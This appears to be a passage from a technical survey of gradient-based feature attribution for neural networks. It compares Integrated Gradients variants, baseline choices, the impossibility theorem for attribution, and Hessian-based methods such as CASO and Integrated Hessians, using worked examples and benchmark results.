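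The table shows the differences on three small functions, using the input (1, 1) and the baseline (0, 0). Each cell contains the scores of the two features.

| Function | Integrated Gradients | Guided IG | Integrated Decision Gradients | ERIG (τ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(2x₁ + x₂, 1) | 0.67, 0.33 | 0, 1 | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| x₁ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.58, 0.42 |

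On the first function, which saturates, Guided IG attributes the entire change in output to x₂, the weaker feature. It moves x₂ first because x₂ has the smaller gradient, and the output reaches its ceiling before x₁ moves. Guided IG satisfies completeness, but because its path depends on the model, it does not satisfy linearity in general.

Integrated Decision Gradients keeps the 2:1 ratio for this function, but its scores add up to 3 when the output changes by 1. The total is the integral of the squared slope along the path, so doubling a model's output quadruples every score. Walker and colleagues write that the method satisfies completeness when the output never falls along the path, but this function is a counterexample. The ranking of the features can still be useful, and a heatmap or a deletion test needs only the ranking.

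For x₁ − x₂, both reweighted methods return zeros. Walker and colleagues made it an axiom that a point contributes nothing if the output isn't changing there along the path. This removes noise from flat stretches, but also real effects that cancel each other.

In the last row, ERIG gives 42% of the credit to a feature that the function doesn't use. In a colour image with 150,528 features, an unused feature's share of each step is at most 1/150,528, so in practice this adds a faint, even background. The shares also depend on the output's units, so multiplying the output by 10 would cut the unused feature's share here to almost nothing. ERIG's scores add up exactly for any number of steps because the shares at each step sum to 1, so completeness doesn't guarantee that the credit went to the right features.

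*IG²* (Zhuo and Ge, 2024) changed both the path and the baseline. The method picks a reference image from another class and adjusts the input's pixels by gradient descent until the activations in the network's second-to-last layer are close to those for the reference. The steps of this search become the path, and its end point becomes the baseline.

They illustrate the benefit with max(x₁, x₂ − 1) at (3, 3). On the straight line from (0, 0), x₁ always exceeds x₂ − 1, so Integrated Gradients gives x₁ the full 3 and x₂ nothing. But setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output only to 2, because x₂ − 1 then determines it. The Shapley values are therefore 2 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. The IG² path ends at (0, 1) and gives x₂ a nonzero score because the path bends; a straight line from (0, 1) would still give x₂ zero. The output rises steadily along the original line, however, so this isn't a case of saturation.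 The gradient misses x₂ because it depends only on the larger term.

### Results on image classifiers

Each of these methods beat plain Integrated Gradients when it came out. Kapishnikov and colleagues compared attribution maps with human annotations of objects, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On an Inception network, Guided IG scored 0.712 and Integrated Gradients 0.655. An edge detector that did not use the network scored 0.610, which means that much of the agreement came from the images themselves. On retina scans, Guided IG scored only 0.619, compared with 0.833 for Integrated Gradients. Guided IG's score rose to 0.863 when the researchers made its path return to the straight line at 20 points.

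Walker and colleagues tested Integrated Decision Gradients on 5,000 ImageNet pictures and three networks, and it came first in all 12 comparisons. In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, a lower score is better. On ResNet101, Integrated Decision Gradients scored 0.108, compared with 0.148 for using only the rising part of the path, 0.155 for Guided IG and 0.181 for Integrated Gradients. Part of the gain came from placing more steps where the output changes fastest. In a separate comparison with evenly spaced steps, Integrated Decision Gradients scored 0.135 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.167.

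On ImageNet, Zhuo and Ge reported a deletion score (lower is better) of 0.115 for IG² and 0.205 for Integrated Gradients. A variant with straight paths that start from training pictures scored 0.116, so that improvement didn't require a bent path. In the insertion test (higher is better), which adds the highest-scoring pixels first, IG² scored clearly higher than that variant, 0.656 against 0.557.

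These are now historical results, mostly from networks of the 2010s. Myana and colleagues ran a newer comparison on six networks, including three vision transformers, which use attention as language models do. They also included Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI), a 2023 method that divides each step's change in output in proportion to the squared gradients. Two of the six networks show the pattern:

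| Method | Insertion, ResNet101 | Deletion, ResNet101 | Insertion, ViT-Base | Deletion, ViT-Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.395 | 0.388 | 0.535 | 0.649 |
| Guided IG | 0.381 | 0.577 | 0.493 | 0.795 |
| IDGI | 0.492 | 0.321 | 0.692 | 0.494 |
| ERIG | 0.489 | 0.327 | 0.693 | 0.490 |

Guided IG no longer shows its earlier advantage over Integrated Gradients. It did worse on deletion in all six networks and on insertion in four. The two studies use different deletion procedures, which may explain some of the reversal, but a ranking that depends on the procedure is a weak reason to prefer a method. Guided IG is also about 20 times slower per step, because each point on its path depends on the one before.

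ERIG and IDGI perform almost equally well. Across six networks and three tests of this kind, ERIG came first nine times, IDGI eight times and Integrated Gradients once. ERIG's average lead was 0.44%, but it trailed IDGI by 0.40% on a second dataset, made up of pet photographs. So the improvement over Integrated Gradients on these tests seems to come mainly from squaring the gradients, which IDGI already did, rather than from the entropy term.

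ERIG's larger gains were in localization and stability. On ImageNet, its maps overlapped with object outlines about 28% better than the next-best method's. Cleaner maps aren't necessarily more faithful, though, as the source tag on the horse pictures showed.

To test stability, Myana and colleagues changed the pictures slightly and recorded the largest change in the map. They report that ERIG improved on the next-best method by about 55 times on average. Two of their three measures use the absolute size of the change, which favours ERIG because ERIG spreads credit thinly and so has small scores. The third divides the change by the size of the map, and on that measure the improvement ranged from 1.4 to 13 times. With one transformer on the pet photographs, ERIG was the least stable of the six methods by this measure.

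In theory, a higher temperature τ should make the map more stable. A small edit to the picture changes the gradients, which changes how the method divides the credit. Myana and colleagues proved that, in a smooth network, the change in the shares has an upper limit that grows with the size of the Hessian and shrinks in proportion to 1/τ. But raising τ also makes the shares more equal, and a map with equal shares everywhere would be stable without showing which parts of the picture matter. They chose τ = 3 after trying values from 0.001 to 1,000.

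They didn't test Integrated Decision Gradients or IG², so it is unclear whether those two methods, which outperformed others on older networks, would also do so on the newer ones.

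## The choice of baseline

Like gradient times input, Integrated Gradients gives a score of zero to any feature that equals its baseline value, so with a black baseline, every black pixel gets zero.

Suppose a model measures how dark a single pixel is, with f = 1 − x, where the brightness x runs from 0 for black to 1 for white. The output for a black pixel is 1. Integrated Gradients gives this pixel a score of 0 with a black baseline, 0.5 with a mid-grey one and 1 with a white one. Each score equals the difference in output between the pixel and the baseline used.

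### Stand-ins for a missing feature

The problem also appears in real classifiers. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) used a black baseline to explain Inception V4's predictions. For a photograph of a killer whale, the attribution map failed to highlight the black parts of the animal. The paper also gives a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A baseline of zero then represents a fatal level rather than a missing measurement. A patient with a level of zero would get a score of zero for blood sugar, even though that value led the model to predict danger.

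Integrated Gradients adapts a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain among participants. A participant can stay out of a game, but an image classifier needs a value for every pixel, so the user has to choose a value that represents absence. Sturmfels and colleagues compared several choices:

| Baseline | Construction | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Single colour | Every pixel has the same colour | Pixels of that colour get a score of zero |
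| Maximum distance | Each pixel takes the extreme value furthest from its own | The baseline still contains a lot of information about the image |
| Blur | A blurred copy of the image | Smooth areas hardly change, so they get low scores |
| Random noise | Pixel values come from a random distribution | Some pixels match their baseline by chance |

"Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines" didn't find a single best baseline. When it tested baselines by deleting the highest-scoring pixels from 1,000 images, those drawn from the training images or from uniform noise did better than most others. But the blurred baseline did as well as those two when the test deleted pixels by blurring them.

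### The effect on a benchmark score

In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much the baseline matters for three path methods, using ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet images. They subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, so a higher result is better.

| Method | Black baseline | Mean baseline | Blurred baseline | Spread |
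|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

Spectral IG changes the path from the baseline to the image. For each colour channel, it uses singular value decomposition to split the difference between the image and the baseline into simple patterns. In photographs, the largest patterns usually contain the broad shapes, and the smallest contain fine texture and noise. The path adds the large patterns before the small ones, with some overlap. At the recommended setting, the largest pattern enters over the first 40% of the path, a pattern half as large enters between 30% and 70%, and the smallest ones enter over the last 40%.

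On this path, a black pixel can brighten and then darken again, because patterns that cancel at that pixel are added at different points. It can therefore get a nonzero score even with a black baseline, but only if its effect depends on other pixels. Otherwise, the contributions from brightening and darkening cancel.

Spectral IG had the smallest spread, but much of its advantage depended on the baseline. With a black baseline, it scored more than twice as high as Integrated Gradients. With a blurred one, its lead was only 0.010, and with the mean image, Guided IG came first. Switching from black to blur raised the score of Integrated Gradients by 0.147, while keeping the black baseline and switching to the spectral path raised it by 0.189. In their main comparison, Kim and colleagues followed common practice and gave all three methods a black baseline, the one with which Integrated Gradients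 scored lowest. They acknowledge that their method still needs a fixed baseline, which may be a poor choice for some inputs.

### A path that stays in a flat region

Pramanik and colleagues argue that Integrated Gradients can fail completely with some baselines. Their example is again ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), this time with the baseline (−1, −1) and the input (0, 0). Along the line between them, x₁ + x₂ rises from −2 to 0 and never reaches 2, so the unit stays off. Every gradient on the line is zero, so both scores are zero. They call this a failure because raising x₁ to 2.1 would raise the output to 0.1.

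In the ReLU example, zero is the right score for both features, because the output stays at 0 when either feature or both return to the baseline value of −1. Equal outputs at the baseline and the input alone would show only that the scores must sum to zero, as the scores of 1 and −1 for x₁ − x₂ also do.

Other pairs of baseline and input give different answers:

| Baseline | Input | Change in output | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ |
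|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−1, −1) | (2.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.076 | 0.024 |
| (0, 0) | (2.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| (2.1, 0) | (0, 0) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |

On the line from the baseline (−1, −1) to the input (2.1, 0), the unit switches on for the last 2.4%, and the scores add up to the 0.1 change in output. About a quarter of the credit goes to x₂ because it also rises, from −1 to 0. With the baseline (0, 0), x₂ doesn't change and gets no credit, although the model, the input and the change in output are the same.

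The answer to the question Pramanik and colleagues had in mind is in the last row. The output is 0.1 lower at (0, 0) than at (2.1, 0), and x₁ is responsible. They acknowledge that the result depends on the baseline, but take the zero scores as a reason to add second derivatives. The Hessian is also zero everywhere on the line from (−1, −1) to (0, 0), so adding second derivatives wouldn't reveal the effect either.

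The argument also applies to smooth functions such as softplus, where the gradients along the path may be tiny instead of zero. If softplus replaces ReLU in this example, the output rises from 0.018 at the baseline to 0.127 at the input, and Integrated Gradients gives each feature half of that rise, 0.054. These scores are small because the change in output is small.

### Averaging over many baselines

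Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors*, proposed averaging Integrated Gradients over many baselines taken from the training data. Their method, Expected Gradients, gives feature i the score

EGᵢ = average of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′))

where each term in the average uses a random training example x′ and a random position α between 0 and 1. This replaces a separate integral for each baseline with a single average. The scores add up to the output at the input minus the average output over the training data, so they explain how this prediction differs from a typical one.

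In the darkness example, suppose the pixel has an average brightness of 0.4 in the training images. A black pixel then gets a score of 0.4 instead of 0. But averaging can give a score of zero to other features that the model uses. In the linear model 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the first feature's score is 3 times the difference between x₁ and its training average, so the score is zero when x₁ equals that average. This is reasonable if you want to know what sets an input apart, but not if you want to know everything the output relies on.

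Erion and colleagues compared the method with Integrated Gradients on 18 scores computed from synthetic data. It did better on 17, usually by around 2%. They report a p-value of 0.00007, but their test treats the 18 scores as independent, even though they all come from the same kind of data and differ mainly in how features are masked. The result is better evidence of a small, consistent gain on that data than of a general advantage.

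The user still has to choose a distribution, as Sturmfels and colleagues point out. They also found that Expected Gradients needs more samples than Integrated Gradients before its scores add up correctly. Erion and colleagues wanted Expected Gradients mainly for training, where they penalised a model for undesirable attributions. One sample per training step was enough because the errors averaged out over many steps.

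### A baseline in the space of predictions

Another approach defines absence by the model's output. *FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) uses a prediction that gives every class the same probability as its reference. The method starts from the input image, changes it in small steps so that the prediction moves towards this reference, and adds up the gradients of the original class's logit along the way.

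The predictions follow the shortest path under a distance based on the Fisher information. The square roots of a set of probabilities are the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1, and the path is an arc on that sphere. With two classes, the halfway point on the arc from a probability of 0.99 to 0.5 is 0.82, instead of 0.745 on a straight line. To find an image for each point on the arc, FRInGe looks for a change to the image that moves the prediction closer to the target, but not too far in one step. It uses the Fisher information, which is the Hessian of the KL divergence, to measure how far the prediction moves. Curvature helps to choose the path, but the scores still come from first derivatives.

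FRInGe uses the image where its search stops as the baseline, rather than choosing one in advance. The scores add up to the change in the logit between that image and the input, even if the search stops before the prediction becomes uniform. Two networks can have different baselines for the same picture, which makes their attribution maps harder to compare.

A prediction can be undecided because evidence is absent or because strong effects cancel. If the margin between two classes is x₁ − x₂, the model is undecided at (0, 0), where neither feature is present, and also at (1, 1), where two strong effects cancel. In tests on six ImageNet networks, FRInGe's clearest improvement was on Magnitude Aligned Scoring, which also takes the sizes of the scores into account. On more standard tests that delete or change pixels, Martino and Tschiatschek describe it only as competitive.

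Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, defend the black image instead. They argue that people and models both read an image from its pixel values, which have a natural zero, just as a car's speed is normally measured relative to the ground. But DETR, a network that locates objects in pictures, still returned boxes and class scores when they gave it a black image, so an empty input doesn't produce an empty output. They considered choosing an output and working back to an input, as FRInGe tries to do approximately, but judged it almost impossible.

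### Stating the comparison

Each of these choices gives a different comparison, so a score is incomplete without its baseline. Sarpong and Commey sum up the choice of baseline as the question "Compared to what?" and recommend reporting the answer with every heatmap. In the darkness example, the complete statement about the black pixel is "it contributes 1 compared with white."

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, tested this view on a system with known equations. They trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a simplified three-variable model of fluid convection that behaves chaotically. They used the equations to work out separate reference answers for saliency, for methods with a built-in baseline such as gradient times input, and for methods with a baseline chosen by the user. They concluded that these groups of methods measure different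 things and don't approximate a single true explanation. A disagreement between a saliency map and an Integrated Gradients map therefore doesn't show that either is wrong.

### The impossibility theorem

Even when the baseline is stated, a score may not tell users what they want to know. People often take a positive score to mean that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score near zero to mean that the feature doesn't matter. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that neither conclusion follows in general for methods that are complete and linear. Linearity here means that if a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

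The theorem concerns what happens to the output when a feature changes by up to some amount δ from its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The baseline value of the feature lies outside this range. If the baseline is a distribution, at least some of its values must do so.
- The possible models include functions that follow any pattern of interest inside the range and continue outside it in a few straight pieces. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this when the pattern is itself made of straight pieces.

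Under these assumptions, for any pattern near the input and any number, there is a model that follows the pattern and gets that number as its score.

An attribution score that satisfies completeness need not reflect how the model behaves near the input. For a model f with one feature, an input of x = 2 and a baseline of x = 0, the score is f(2) − f(0). One such model starts at 0, falls to −0.5 at x = 1.5 and then rises with a slope of 1 until x = 2.5, so it is back at 0 when x = 2. This model and its mirror image, −f, both get a score of zero, but increasing x from 2 raises the output of the first and lowers the output of the second. Changing the first model so that it starts at −1 raises its score to 1, even if the model stays the same between x = 1.5 and x = 2.5. The same construction works with more features if the model ignores all the others.

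Bilodeau and colleagues express the result as a limit on any test that uses only the attribution score. For example, if a test has to detect whether the output rises with the feature, its worst-case rate of correct detections can't exceed its worst-case rate of false alarms, so its worst-case performance is no better than random guessing.

The theorem covers Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients, Guided IG, Spectral IG and SHAP, which estimates Shapley values using the training data as a baseline. When a model is a sum of one-feature functions, any path from the baseline to the input credits each feature with exactly the change in its own function, so a better path can't avoid the problem. FRInGe falls outside the theorem because its baseline depends on the model, but that isn't evidence that it answers these questions any better.

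The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The gradient does show whether the output responds to a small enough change in a feature. Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements, a broader claim than Bilodeau and colleagues proved.

They question, for example, an analysis of cancer trials by Ruishan Liu, Shemra Rizzo and colleagues (2021), which used Shapley values to study the trials' eligibility rules. Liu, Rizzo and colleagues concluded that rules with values close to zero had no effect on the measure of patient survival. The theorem means that a value near zero isn't enough to support this conclusion, though the conclusion may still be true.

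### Worst cases and trained networks

The theorem is about the worst case, and training might rarely produce models like the ones in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues first addressed this by proving that the score can often have the wrong sign even for very simple functions. For the family axⁿ − x at x = 1, where a is drawn from a normal distribution and the baseline is suitable, the score and the slope have different signs for at least a quarter of the functions.

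They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. For each network, they took 20 test examples and tried to predict from the scores whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all the experiments. On the tabular data, the gradient and other local methods sometimes did much better. On the images, every method was close to guessing, possibly because each feature was a single pixel, which may have little effect by itself.

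*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) objects that the theorem is unsurprising, because nobody expects a simple linear summary to capture a complicated model. This is fair for complete descriptions of a model, but the theorem rules out reliably answering even a single yes-or-no question, and a counterexample needs only one feature and a few straight lines.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that users should define a concrete task before choosing a method. If the task is to find out whether the output changes when a feature changes by up to 5%, you can try values in that range. They calculated how many random trials this takes when the output can't change faster than the input and any change above 1% counts. By their formula, five trials detect such an effect in one feature at least 92% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, a detection rate above 90% takes about 20,000 trials,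 and the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

To find out what happens when one feature returns to its baseline value, you can set it to that value and run the model once more instead of using attribution. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives x₁ a score of ½, but setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by 1. This direct test is practical for a few features, such as one column of a table or a watermark treated as a single unit, but not for every combination of pixels in an image.

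## The Hessian of ImageNet classifiers

The functions used so far to test second derivatives had one or two features. In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) tested whether adding the Hessian changes the attribution maps of full-size image classifiers. Their method has no baseline. It looks for the small change to an image that raises the network's loss the most, and scores each pixel by the size of its change. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the predicted class.

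They replaced the loss with its Taylor expansion around the picture. With g for the gradient of the loss and H for its Hessian, the two versions choose the change d that maximises

CAFO: g·d − λ₁·(sum of |dᵢ|) − λ₂·(sum of dᵢ²)

CASO: g·d + ½ d·H·d − λ₁·(sum of |dᵢ|) − λ₂·(sum of dᵢ²)

CAFO and CASO stand for context-aware first-order and second-order interpretation. The λ₂ penalty keeps the change to the image small, and the λ₁ penalty limits it to a few pixels. To isolate the effect of the Hessian H, Singla and colleagues first set λ₁ to zero. CAFO then gives g/(2λ₂), which is the gradient g rescaled. CASO gives (2λ₂I − H)⁻¹g, where I is the identity matrix. This is the gradient stretched along the directions in which the loss curves upwards.

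If the loss curves upwards faster than the penalty grows, a larger change is always better and the problem has no solution. λ₂ must therefore exceed L/2, where L is the largest eigenvalue of H (the strongest curvature in any direction). Singla and colleagues set λ₂ to L/2 + 10. CASO then magnifies the most curved direction by a factor of 1 + L/20 relative to a direction with no curvature, so the Hessian makes little difference unless L is a sizeable fraction of 20.

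### Where the curvature comes from

Since the logits of a ReLU network have no curvature, the loss gets all of its curvature from softmax. Singla and colleagues derived the exact result:

g = W(p − y)

H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Column i of W is the gradient of class i's logit with respect to the pixels, p lists the predicted probabilities, and y is 1 for the predicted class and 0 for the others. The matrix in the middle is the Fisher information of softmax, which Fisher Scope also uses.

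H is also the covariance matrix of the logit gradients, with each class weighted by its probability. The loss therefore curves along a direction if moving that way changes the logits of the likely classes by different amounts. If all the logits rise by the same amount, the probabilities stay the same and the loss doesn't curve. A covariance matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so this loss never curves downwards.

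The formula saves a lot of memory. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so 1,000 logit gradients are enough to find the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of a matrix with 22.7 billion entries. For ResNet-50, this took about 4.2 seconds per picture on a 2017 graphics card.

A classifier with two features and three classes shows how the Hessian can alter the scores. The first feature is added to the logit of class 1, the second to the logit of class 2, and the logit of class 3 is constant. If the model predicts class 1, the gradient of the loss is (p₁ − 1, p₂). The Hessian has p₁(1 − p₁) and p₂(1 − p₂) on the diagonal and −p₁p₂ elsewhere. The last two columns of the table give the size of the second feature's score as a percentage of the first's, with λ₂ = ½.

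| Probabilities | Gradient | Diagonal of H | Off-diagonal entry | CAFO | CASO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | (−0.4, 0.3) | 0.24, 0.21 | −0.18 | 75% | 81% |
| 0.98, 0.015, 0.005 | (−0.02, 0.015) | 0.0196, 0.0148 | −0.0147 | 75% | 75% |

At 60% confidence, the Hessian's leading eigenvector points along (−1, 0.92), while the gradient points along (−1, 0.75). CASO moves the scores part of the way towards the eigenvector. At 98% confidence, CASO and CAFO give almost identical scores.

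### The rank-one theorem

Singla and colleagues proved that the two methods agree in the limit of many classes and a confident prediction. With c classes, they assume that every class except the predicted one has the same small probability ε, so the predicted class has probability 1 − (c − 1)ε. As c grows and cε goes to zero, the Hessian approaches a rank-one matrix, so the loss bends only in one direction, which is parallel to the gradient.

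The proof starts with the curvature of the loss as a function of the logits:

- Lowering the predicted class's logit and raising all the others equally gives a curvature of about cε.
- Raising some of the other logits and lowering others, with no net change, gives a curvature of ε. There are c − 2 independent directions of this kind.
- Raising all the logits together gives no curvature.

With 1,000 classes, the curvature in the first direction is about 1,000 times that in any of the 998 directions that shift probability among the other classes. The square root of the sum of the squares of those 998 curvatures is about 3% of the first curvature, and this share shrinks as the number of classes grows.

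The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits is p − y, which is −(c − 1)ε for the predicted class and ε for every other class. Following it also lowers the predicted logit and raises the rest equally, so it points in the direction of strongest curvature. Multiplying either vector by W gives the same pattern of pixels, the gradient g.

If the loss curves only along the gradient g, including the Hessian H makes the best change to the input longer but leaves its direction the same. Attribution maps are rescaled before display, so the resulting map looks the same.

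The conversion from logits to pixels is a weak point in this argument. The 998 small curvatures lie along different directions in logit space, but W may map many of them onto similar patterns of pixels. For instance, if the unlikely classes differ mainly in how they respond to green backgrounds, their curvatures add up along that pattern, and the total can be comparable to the main curvature. Singla and colleagues checked the rank-one approximation in simulations with up to 1,000 classes, and the error fell quickly as classes were added. But they avoided this problem by using random logit gradients, which point in many different directions, while related classes in a trained network may well have similar gradients.

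Equal probabilities for all the other classes are also unrealistic. If a network assigns 98% probability to one dog breed and divides the rest between two similar breeds, the other 997 classes hardly matter, and the prediction behaves like one with three classes. In the three-class example, the leading eigenvector at 98% confidence points along (−1, 0.85), which is still not parallel to the gradient. CASO and CAFO agree at that confidence because the Hessian has become small compared with the penalty. If λ₂ is reduced in proportion to L, CASO's ratio goes back up to 79%.

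Singla and colleagues list small numbers of classes as an open question, but the answer for two classes follows from their formula. As with Fisher Scope when there are two possible next tokens, the Hessian has curvature in only one direction, the difference between the two logit gradients, and the gradient of the loss is parallel to it at any level of confidence. In a ReLU network that gives a yes-or-no diagnosis, CASO without the λ₁ penalty therefore always produces the same map as the plain gradient, and the Hessian can change the map only when at least three classes are plausible.

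### The test on 1,000 pictures

Singla and colleagues computed both maps for 1,000 random ImageNet validation images with ResNet-50. They set λ₁ to zero, scaled the maps to the same length and plotted the distance between them against the network's confidence. The maps were nearly the same when confidence was high and differed significantly when it was low.

SE-ResNet-50, which also contains sigmoid units, showed a similar trend. The theorem doesn't cover this network because its logits are curved. Their curvature adds a second term to the Hessian of the loss, the sum of the logits' Hessians, each multiplied by its class's entry in p − y. This term need not be parallel to the gradient.

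A simpler explanation fits both networks. As the predicted probability approaches 1, both parts of the Hessian shrink toward zero, while 2λ₂ stays at 20 or more. *DLCFT* (2022), a paper on continual learning, derives this shrinkage for the softmax part. The two maps would therefore become more similar at high confidence even if the Hessian and the gradient pointed in different directions. The experiment is consistent with the theorem, but it can't show that the theorem's mechanism makes the maps similar.

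The numerical method may also have made the maps look more alike. For this plot, Singla and colleagues ran ten steps of an iterative search, starting from zero perturbation. The first step is exactly along the gradient, so if the search stops too early, the computed CASO result is closer to CAFO than the exact CASO solution is.

They conjectured that the second-order map is more faithful for low-confidence pictures because it accounts for curvature. They showed that the maps differ, but not which one better matches what the network depends on. Like Fisher Scope, CASO also misses any pixel whose influence on ResNet-50 begins only after some unit switches on.

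### Scoring pixels in groups

The λ₁ penalty is meant to address a different problem, which is that gradient methods score each pixel as if all the others stayed fixed. Singla and colleagues wanted to find the group of pixels whose combined change raises the loss most. Checking every possible group would take far too long, so they penalized the sum of absolute changes, which pushes most entries of d to exactly zero.

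They chose λ₁ separately for each picture. Starting at 0.00001, they repeatedly multiplied it by ten until the map was blank. Among the maps in which at least 75% of the pixels were zero, they kept the one with the highest loss. In their examples, these maps were less noisy than gradient maps cut to the same sparsity, and highlighted the object more cleanly. They judged this by eye because they considered measuring map quality an unsolved problem.

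In CAFO, however, the penalty doesn't make the pixels interact. The first-order objective is a sum of separate terms, one for each entry of d, so each can be solved alone. The solution is

dᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − λ₁, 0) / (2λ₂)

The first-order method takes the plain gradient, shrinks the magnitude of each entry by λ₁, and sets entries with magnitude below λ₁ to zero. It gives no extra credit to two pixels that matter only in combination. Other pixels can affect a pixel's score only through the choice of λ₁, which is the same for the whole image. CASO includes interactions through the off-diagonal entries of the Hessian H, but in a ReLU network these interactions come only from the softmax.

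*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) later included CAFO and CASO among the baselines for a new method. The comparison used four networks on ImageNet and on a dataset of bird species, with 1,000 correctly classified pictures. Its faithfulness test replaces the highest-scoring pixels and measures how much the network's accuracy falls. CAFO and CASO had the same average score, to two decimals, in all eight combinations of network and dataset. With ResNet, for example, both scored 0.19 on ImageNet and 0.41 on the birds.

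The network tends to be confident on pictures it classifies correctly, so this result agrees with the earlier experiment but provides little evidence about uncertain predictions. It also gives little support to the grouping penalty. Integrated Gradients, which has no such penalty, scored higher than CAFO in seven of the eight combinations. On the birds, CAFO's maps were no more concentrated than those of Integrated Gradients.

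### Fewer classes and other outputs

Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023) point out in *SmoothHess* that the closed form can't be used for a single logit, an internal unit or the output of a regression model, because it depends on softmax. For those outputs of a ReLU network, CASO reduces to CAFO unless the network is smoothed first.

Torop and colleagues also tested the exact Hessian of the predicted class's probability on three datasets with ten classes each. They used the Taylor expansion to find the change of a given size that should lower this probability most, applied it to the picture and counted how often the network kept its original prediction. If the Hessian helps describe the network's behaviour near the picture, the network should keep its prediction less often than when the change is chosen using the gradient alone.

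The exact Hessian helped slightly, doing better than the gradient alone in 11 of 15 comparisons, worse in three and the same in one. The largest improvement was 2.3 percentage points, and the largest deterioration was 3.0. On the colour photographs of CIFAR10, 41.0% of predictions survived changes of length 0.3 based on the gradient alone, and 40.5% survived when the Hessian was added, a difference of one picture in 200. Averaging the gradient over random nearby points, without the Hessian, reduced the figure to 27.5%. The curvature at the picture itself was therefore much less useful than information from nearby points, even with only ten classes.

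Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations*, reported a result more favourable to second derivatives. They looked for the parts of a picture that support two competing classes, such as the black legs and fan-shaped tail shared by two species of raven. They scored locations in a hidden layer rather than pixels, using the gradient term plus ½ a·H·a, where a is the list of activations at one location. This sum estimates how much the output would change if those activations doubled.

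Wang and Vasconcelos's most accurate explanations combined these second-order scores with a separate network trained to predict how difficult each picture is. Singla and colleagues expected curvature to matter in cases like this, where several classes remain plausible. However, Wang and Vasconcelos measured accuracy by comparing the regions in their explanations with body parts and scene elements that people had annotated as similar across classes. Their result suggests that curvature helps locate features that people also find ambiguous, but it doesn't show whether the classifier's output depends on those features.

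## Integrated Hessians and H-Sets: scores for pairs and groups of features

CASO uses the Hessian to adjust one score per pixel, while other methods use second derivatives to score pairs of features. In the phrase "not bad", for example, "bad" is negative by itself, but the two words together are mildly positive. Scoring each word separately can't capture this interaction, so a pair score measures the effect two features have together beyond their separate effects.

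### Applying Integrated Gradients to its own output

*Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2021) introduces Integrated Hessians, a method that applies Integrated Gradients twice. The first application gives each feature i a score φᵢ(x). If the model is smooth, this score changes smoothly with the input, so Integrated Gradients can explain φᵢ too. Feature j's score in this second explanation is Γᵢⱼ, the part of feature i's importance that comes from feature j.

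Differentiating φᵢ with respect to xⱼ turns the slope inside its integral into a second derivative. It also brings out a factor of α, because a change in xⱼ moves the point at position α on the path by only α times as much. The second application then follows φᵢ from the baseline to the input. At position β on that path, feature i is only β times its full distance from the baseline, which adds a factor of β. For two different features, the result is

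Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)(xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

A feature's score with itself, its main effect, has an additional first-order term, because φᵢ also contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ:

Γᵢᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² · ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ · ∂²f/∂xᵢ²(x′ + αβ(x − x′)) dα dβ

For f = x₁x₂, with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1), the cross derivative is 1 everywhere, so Γ₁₂ is the integral of αβ, which is ½ · ½ = ¼. For Γ₁₁, the second derivative is 0 and the slope along x₁ at the point (αβ, αβ) is αβ, whose integral is also ¼. By symmetry, all four entries are ¼, and they add up to the output of 1.

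Each row in the table adds up to that feature's Integrated Gradients score, here ½, because the second application of Integrated Gradients also satisfies completeness. All the entries therefore add up to the change in output. Integrated Hessians also satisfies implementation invariance and linearity, and Γᵢⱼ always equals Γⱼᵢ. If a feature doesn't interact with any other feature, its main effect equals its Integrated Gradients score.

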